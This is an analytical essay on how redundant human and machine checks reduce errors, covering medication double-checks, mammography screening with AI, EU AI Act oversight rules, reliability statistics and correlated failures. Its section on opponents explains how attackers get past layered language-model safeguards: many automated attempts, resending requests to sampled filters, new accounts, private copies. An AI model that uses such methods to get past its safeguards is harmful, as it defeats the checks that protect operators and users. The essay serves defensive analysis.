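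Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

For these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. That is consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study included too few independent checks to establish whether they work.

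Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which no rule required it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. A nurse who asks for help may already suspect a problem, which gives the second nurse a reason to look carefully. But the checks were not randomly assigned, and nurses who ask for them may also be more careful in general.

Koyama and colleagues reviewed the earlier evidence in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found 13 studies, only three of good quality. These four have the most informative comparisons:

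| Study | Result of double-checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on three Australian wards, 1992 | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, against 2.98 with one check | Relied partly on voluntary error reports |
| US insulin trial, 2016 | Odds of error 15% lower (from 41% lower to 21% higher) | Counted errors differently in the two groups |
| Finnish observational study, 2015 | Odds of error 56% lower (28% to 73%) | No random assignment |
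| US simulation, 2018 | Caught 33% of wrong doses, against 9%, and 100% of wrong drugs, against 54% | The two groups gave different drugs |

The Australian trial was by far the largest, with 129,234 doses, but it probably missed most errors. Koyama and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 25% of doses, about a hundred times the rate the trial recorded. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. In the simulation, pairs of nurses still missed two-thirds of the wrong doses, and some junior nurses deferred to senior colleagues.

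The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce. But it argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. That is reasonable, since most of the evidence concerns checks that were not independent.

Reviewers can miss an error even when they check the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the patient although nurses could have caught them at the double-check. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step where the error occurred but didn't notice it.

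### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Breast screening provides better evidence for adding a second reviewer. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who didn't know each other's conclusions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

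The second reading of the mammograms found 13% more cancers. For each extra cancer found, there were about 1,200 more readings and between six and seven more false alarms. Other estimates of the benefit are smaller. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports 148 cancers found with double reading and 137 with single reading among 28,636 women, and the difference in detection rates was not statistically significant.

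These readers had an advantage over most of the nurses because each formed a separate opinion of the whole image, but they could still make errors on the same images. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening*, the plan for a large British trial, notes that both readers normally took a batch of 30 to 50 women's images in the same order. If attention fell towards the end of a batch, both would be least alert when reading the same women's images. The trial's results, reported in 2016, showed that giving the two readers different orders made no significant difference to the number of cancers they found.

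### How extra guards can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. He described three ways this can happen.

Adding a guard can introduce a common cause of failure. Suppose each guard has a 0.1% chance of working for thieves, and one such guard can defeat all the other protections. The chance of employing at least one is then 0.5% at a site with five guards and 4.9% at a site with 50. A milder form of this problem arises when a second nurse sees the first nurse's result before checking it, since the first nurse's mistake can become the second's starting point.

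People may also check less carefully when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. If one reviewer working alone catches 90% of errors, two independent reviewers who are each as careful would catch 99%. If each relaxes and catches only 65%, together they miss 0.35², or about 12%, which is more than the 10% one careful reviewer misses. To do better than that reviewer, each of the two must catch more than about 68%. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this spreading of responsibility among the known objections to double-checking.

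Sagan's third concern was that people take greater risks when they feel protected. Suppose a company's model errs on 1% of cases. The company adds a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, then switches to a cheaper model that errs on 3%. Customers now receive errors in 1.2% of cases, up from 1% before the company added the reviewer.

Sagan shows that extra guards can do harm, but not how often they do. In the mammogram studies, the second reader found cancers the first had missed, which is evidence against treating his argument as a general law. To tell which effect is larger, an organisation has to measure the errors that remain after review.

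### Why rare mistakes are hard to catch

People who watch for rare events often become less likely to notice them over time. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* traces the evidence for this "vigilance decrement" to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer signals as a half-hour session went on. The decline is steeper when events come quickly and the signals are hard to see.

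Reviewers don't always tire in this way. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, mammogram readers mostly improved as a session went on. A radar signal disappears, but a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader needs it. The readers may also care more about finding cancer than laboratory volunteers care about finding a target. People who review AI output can take as long as they need only if their employer allows it. A reviewer who must approve 2,000 outputs in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each.

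Rarity can also make a fully alert reviewer miss more mistakes, because the reviewer needs stronger evidence to believe that an unlikely mistake has occurred. Suppose each output gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. On the reviewer's scale, right outputs average 0 and wrong ones 2.5, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer knows how common mistakes are, and treats missing one as ten times as costly as a false alarm. The policy with the lowest expected cost then gives these results:

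| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of mistakes missed | Mistakes left per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.8 |
| 1% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 72% | 0.7 |

When the model's error rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the number of mistakes that get past the reviewer falls by a factor of only about 2.7. The reviewer misses a larger share of the better model's mistakes, so a company that measured a false acceptance rate of 10% with its old model would seriously underestimate the rate for the new one if it reused that figure.

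### When people use advice from AI

The broadest evidence on combining people with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

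Most of those systems are now old, but the same loss is still possible. Like an agent that revises its own work, a reviewer can change right answers to wrong ones, and the better the model, the fewer such changes it takes to cancel the benefit of review.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews more recent medical studies and finds the same difficulty with language models. In one trial, 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases, some using only conventional resources and others also using GPT-4. The doctors' median scores for reasoning were 74% without the model and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

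Doctors can also accept wrong suggestions from AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product, but that the experimenters had made up. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. A real product would have to be very poor to be wrong so often. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in clinics.

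A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Both figures cover the same cases, so the difficulty of the cancers can't explain the drop. If an AI missed 10% of cancers and people found all those it flagged, this drop would raise the share missed by both from 2.9% to 6.1%. But the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

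Teaching people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, some received language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or an expert colleague.

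Sánchez suggests that assistance works best when a person can check it with little effort. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the trials, though none of them tested it. If it is right, reviewers would also have trouble with machine-written code and reports. A programmer with good tests can quickly find some faults in generated code, but without tests has to work out what the code does. A reader who wants to know what a report left out has to go back to its sources.

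Long use of an AI system may also weaken the skill that makes a reviewer useful. Before four Polish centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors there found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after its introduction, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell to 22.4%. Differences in patients or season may have contributed to the drop, because the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random.

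### A screening programme that divides the work

The strongest evidence that people and AI can be combined safely comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram without the marks before looking at them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

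A fixed rule therefore determined where to use redundancy, much as confidence thresholds determine when to hand a case to a person. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main safety results. Interval cancers are those that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

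| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the programme found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. The trial was designed to test whether the rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed that test but did not clearly reduce interval cancers.

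Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterward (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Since the groups were assigned at random, they should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Many of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is encouraging, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

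### Where the improvement came from

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), reports 244 cancers among about 40,000 women screened with AI. Of these cancers, 208 were in the 2,875 women whose images the AI gave a score of 10. Radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of these women, compared with about one in 5,000 of those with a score of 7 or below.

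This makes the second radiologist's time much more productive. In the study of 99,013 mammograms, a second reader found 13% more cancers than the first. If that increase held in every risk group, second readings would find one extra cancer for about every 120 high-risk images, compared with one for about every 7,700 of the others.

Lång and colleagues also told the radiologists each image's risk score, intending to bias their reading. They expected this to reduce false alarms on low-risk images and missed cancers on high-risk ones. The radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but in the full trial they recalled only 38.9% of that group, so they weren't simply obeying the software. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on it too much over time.

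Other designs hide the AI's opinion from the radiologists until they have read the image, to keep it independent. In one Swedish study of this kind, with 55,581 women, one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. MASAI's increase was much larger, but the studies used different software and populations, so comparing them can't show which design is better. MASAI also tested its scores, marks and reading rule together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

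The trial's comparison group also had less redundancy than "double reading" suggests, because in that region the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, as in a primed medicine check. Independent readings might have found more cancers, which would make the AI's advantage smaller. The trial took place in one Swedish region, with one brand of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

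Transpara makes mistakes, but Sánchez describes such software as always giving the same output for the same input, so running it again on a cancer it had scored too low would not help. Most of the variation in judgement in this system comes from the radiologists. When the software failed to produce a score, as it did for 342 women, a fixed rule sent the images for ordinary double reading.

Earlier studies cited by Lång and colleagues found that the trial's version of the software gave the top score of 10 to 87–90% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares what appears to be the same version with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists already find at screening (93.5%, compared with 87.1%), but did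 no better on interval cancers, which they miss.

### The two-person rule in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph requires redundant human checks for remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face from a street camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a person unlocks a phone.

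The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these uses, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

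If each person independently accepts 10% of false matches, the two together accept 1%. If the second person knows that the first has confirmed a match, and therefore accepts 60% of the false ones that reach them, the two together accept 6%. The Act's introductory text allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It doesn't require the organisation to hide the first person's conclusion, or the system's own score, from the second.

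Even two reviewers who never communicate may make the same mistake. The system selects the faces in its database that look most like the person in the image, so a false match that reaches them is likely to be a close lookalike. Article 14 also says that reviewers should be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Doctors followed planted errors after 20 hours of AI training, which is a reason to test how many false matches trained reviewers accept.

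## Rare and deliberately provoked failures

If a model errs on one case in 100, a second model misses one in 100 of those errors, and a human reviewer misses one in 100 of the errors that remain, multiplying the rates gives an expected rate of one uncaught error per million cases. Confirming this rate requires testing the system, and the test may need to be far larger than anyone can run.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

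Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, independently. It then passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To support a bound of one in a million, the tester needs three million cases without a failure. If one case fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million cases in total to support the same bound.

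The cases also have to be representative and different from each other. If an agent passed all 20 attempts at each of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, it would have 10,140 clean runs, and the formula would give an upper bound of just under 0.03% on its failure rate. But an agent that can't handle a certain kind of request will fail it on all 20 attempts, so for recurring errors the sample size is 507 and the bound is about 0.6%.

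A company that handles 1,000 refund requests a day would take more than eight years to handle three million. Someone would also have to check whether each output was right, which at one minute each would take one person about 28 years of full-time work. Failures that nobody can overlook, such as car crashes, are much easier to count.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles,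 or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse on injuries.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are very close to the required 275 million, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The required miles would also have to be free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. If that death counts as a failure, the upper bound is at least 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. If it doesn't, the human rate should also leave out crashes in which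 someone else ran into the car.

### Failure rates that no test can reach

Aircraft computers have to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait about 114 years.

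Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate can still require impractically long testing. In one of the programs that Butler and Finelli examined, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. At that pace the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft target, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

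Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), reached the same limit by calculating what an observer should believe after a clean test. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure has to be nearly convinced that the system is that reliable before the test begins.

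A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If all n of its past projects succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next system still has about an 8% chance of falling short, even if the new project resembles the old ones.

Neither pair of researchers claims that very reliable software can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for that reliability came from many copies in daily use, after the company had put the switches into service. Gathering evidence this way is sensible for an AI agent whose early mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but it is a poor approach where the first serious failure could kill someone.

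The limit also differs between systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that their earlier argument had set one numerical limit for all software. They accepted that faster computers made very long simulated tests possible, but it is then uncertain whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise every failure, since a type of mistake that it always passes would go undetected even in three million tests.

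### Why multiplying the layers doesn't escape the limit

Redundancy seems to let engineers establish very low failure rates without testing for them directly, because they can measure moderate failure rates and multiply them. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs each fail on one input in a million, and a majority vote decides the output. If the programs fail independently, the vote fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one failure per 100 million hours, and engineers don't have to test more than a few million inputs.

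Without the assumption of independence, the same measurements are consistent with any failure rate from zero to about 1% per hour. To narrow that range, the engineers would have to show directly that joint failures are rare enough, which takes as much testing as showing that failures of the whole system are rare enough.

The same thing happens with layers of checking around a language model. Suppose a filter and a model judge each miss one wrong output in 1,000. In a test with 100,000 wrong outputs, each would miss about 100, enough to measure both rates well. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint rate of one in a million. But suppose a shared blind spot makes both miss one further output in 100,000. The pair then lets through about 11 times as many errors as the multiplied rate predicts, yet the test has a one-in-three chance of showing no joint misses.

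The separate measurements show only that the pair misses at most one in 1,000, the rate for the better layer alone. Common-cause models can estimate how many failures the layers share, but at these rates the estimate is mostly judgement. In their September 2026 review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie advise engineers not to multiply component reliabilities unless they have grounds for assuming that the components fail independently.

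Multiplying a model's failure rate by the probability that a check is faulty is better justified. When a part is simple enough, proofs and careful inspection can support the claim that it has no faults, which Littlewood and Strigini call evidence for the probability of perfection. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake on one case in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that a fixed check stops every such mistake. No mistakes get through if the engineers are right, and at most one case in 1,000 does if they are wrong. The expected rate is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, however much the model's mistakes overlap with the check's faults. This argument supports deterministic checks, but it doesn't work for a second language model, because no one could be 99% sure that a model judge never errs.

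The 99% is itself a judgement that may be too high. In his 2025 slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini remarks that intensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". Even a small chance that the analysis is wrong can account for most of the expected failure rate. If an analysis puts the rate at one per billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that it is mistaken and the true rate is one per 100,000 hours, the expected rate is about one per ten million hours. This is 100 times the claimed figure.

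### When the use or the model changes

Every bound so far assumes that future cases and the future system will be like those in the test. Suppose a refund agent errs on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 10% of unusual ones, such as orders split between two cards. If 1% of requests are unusual, it errs on about 0.2% of all requests. If the company starts selling in a country where 10% of requests are unusual, the same agent will err on about 1.1% of requests there, more than five times the rate in its old record.

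Clubic describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. This is useful confirmation from outside the company. But in Austin the cars had 4% more crashes than people did. A difference that small may be chance, but it is clearly not a 68% reduction. In May 2026 Waymo also paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Millions of miles on city streets provide little evidence about that situation. IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

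A change to the system itself can be harder to notice. When a company uses a model over the internet, the provider may alter the model without changing its name. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that the evidence expires when the model, the prompt, the documents it searches, its tools, its permissions or the workflow changes. Engineers should record each change and retest whatever it may have affected.

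An update that fixes one fault can also introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that users can't be confident a corrected program is even as reliable as before unless they are confident that the correction added no new fault. The only way the two researchers saw to gain that confidence was to run the program for a long time. By this standard, a company that has run three million cases without a failure loses much of that evidence when its provider updates the model.

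Throwing away all the old evidence would be too strict if an update changes very little, but someone has to show that the change is small. One precaution is to keep using a fixed version of the model for as long as the provider offers it. Another is to run a fixed set of test cases every day. With 1,000 cases, a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 1% would probably be obvious, since about ten cases would fail instead of one. If the rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the same set has only about a 1% chance of containing even one failure. Daily tests can detect large changes in ordinary performance but are very unlikely to detect changes in rare failures.

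Pan and colleagues suggest treating each update as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it. They illustrate the statistics with 479 occasions on which test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by 2% a month, but the events were so unevenly spread that the fall could easily be chance, so the researchers would keep monitoring rather than report progress. This analysis requires the mileage. The equivalent for AI agents would be the number of tasks or tool calls, which public collections of incidents usually leave out.

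### An opponent who looks for the holes

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, such as a broken alarm or a tired nurse, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The comparison works well for accidents, where the holes line up by chance, but it is misleading when an opponent is looking for a way through all the slices.

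Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, independently. Together they miss 0.05², or 0.25%, which sounds very safe. But the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

A third layer of the same quality lowers an opponent's chance of success to about 12%, but 20,000 attempts raise it back to 92%, and a program can send that many requests automatically. Research has found that the layered safeguards around language models are vulnerable to this kind of search.

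The 5% figure is also doubtful against an opponent. Testers measure it on the attacks they thought of, but an opponent chooses the cases and can learn from each refusal. The 3/n upper bound on the failure rate, which comes from n tests without a failure, therefore doesn't apply to attacks unlike those tested.

Randomness in the layers makes it easier for an attacker to find a request that gets through. If a layer is a sampled model that misses a particular request 5% of the time, the attacker can keep resending that request until the layer misses it. A deterministic layer that rejects a request once will reject it every time, so the attacker has to find a different one. But a request that does get through will keep working until someone fixes the flaw. Designs such as CaMeL prevent the attacker from triggering some actions at all, so the defence doesn't have to recognise every attack.

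Defenders reply that an opponent rarely gets unlimited free attempts. Each layer that a request has to pass raises the expected cost of a success, from 400 attempts with two layers to 8,000 with three. At 50 cents an attempt, that is the difference between $200 and $4,000, which is enough to discourage someone who wants a fraudulent $300 refund. Failed attempts also leave traces. Suppose the operator notices some of them and closes the account:

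| Layers, each missing 5% | Success within 1,000 unwatched attempts | Success if each failure has a 1% chance of closing the account | Success if that chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | almost 100% | 84% | 51% |
| Two | 92% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Three | 12% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

In the last two columns, the opponent can continue until the account closes. Even a small chance of detection makes the second layer far more valuable, because the opponent must go undetected through hundreds of failed attempts, on average, before succeeding. This is a good reply, and it explains why security engineers keep adding layers they know are imperfect.

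This reply depends on the operator being able to recognise the same opponent again. An opponent who opens ten new accounts against two layers has an 89% chance of success if each failure has a 1% chance of closing the account, and a 39% chance of success if each failure has a 5% chance of closing it. The reply is also weaker when the opponent can practise on a private copy of the model, where nobody sees the failures, or when a single success does so much harm that a cost of $4,000 would not deter the opponent.

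### What standards and the EU AI Act ask for

Functional-safety standards cover equipment whose failure could hurt people. The general standard, IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), has four safety integrity levels. At the strictest level, a system that runs continuously may fail dangerously at most about once in 100 million hours, while one that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, may fail on at most one in 10,000 demands. To show this with 95% confidence, the shutdown system would need 30,000 demands without a failure, and the continuous system would need 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years.

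For hardware, the standard can require enough redundancy for the safety function to survive one or more faults, depending on the level and on how well the equipment detects its own failures. Designers must include common-cause failures in their calculations, so they can't just multiply individual failure probabilities. For software, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing when engineers validate a system at the strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. It therefore also prescribes working practices for each level. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that the standard's users still had no agreement on how reliable software developed with those practices is.

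ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, lets designers split a strict safety requirement between two redundant parts that each meet a lower level, but only if they show that the parts are sufficiently independent. Designers should bear this burden of proof because they are the ones who want credit for the redundancy.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. The article sets no failure rate and no standard for how independent a backup must be. A provider could use a second model that shares most of the first one's mistakes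 and still describe it as technical redundancy, though it would be hard to argue that this made the system as resilient as possible.

The article treats deliberate attacks separately. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail. The defenders' argument for layers relies on detection and response.

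The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties too. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.
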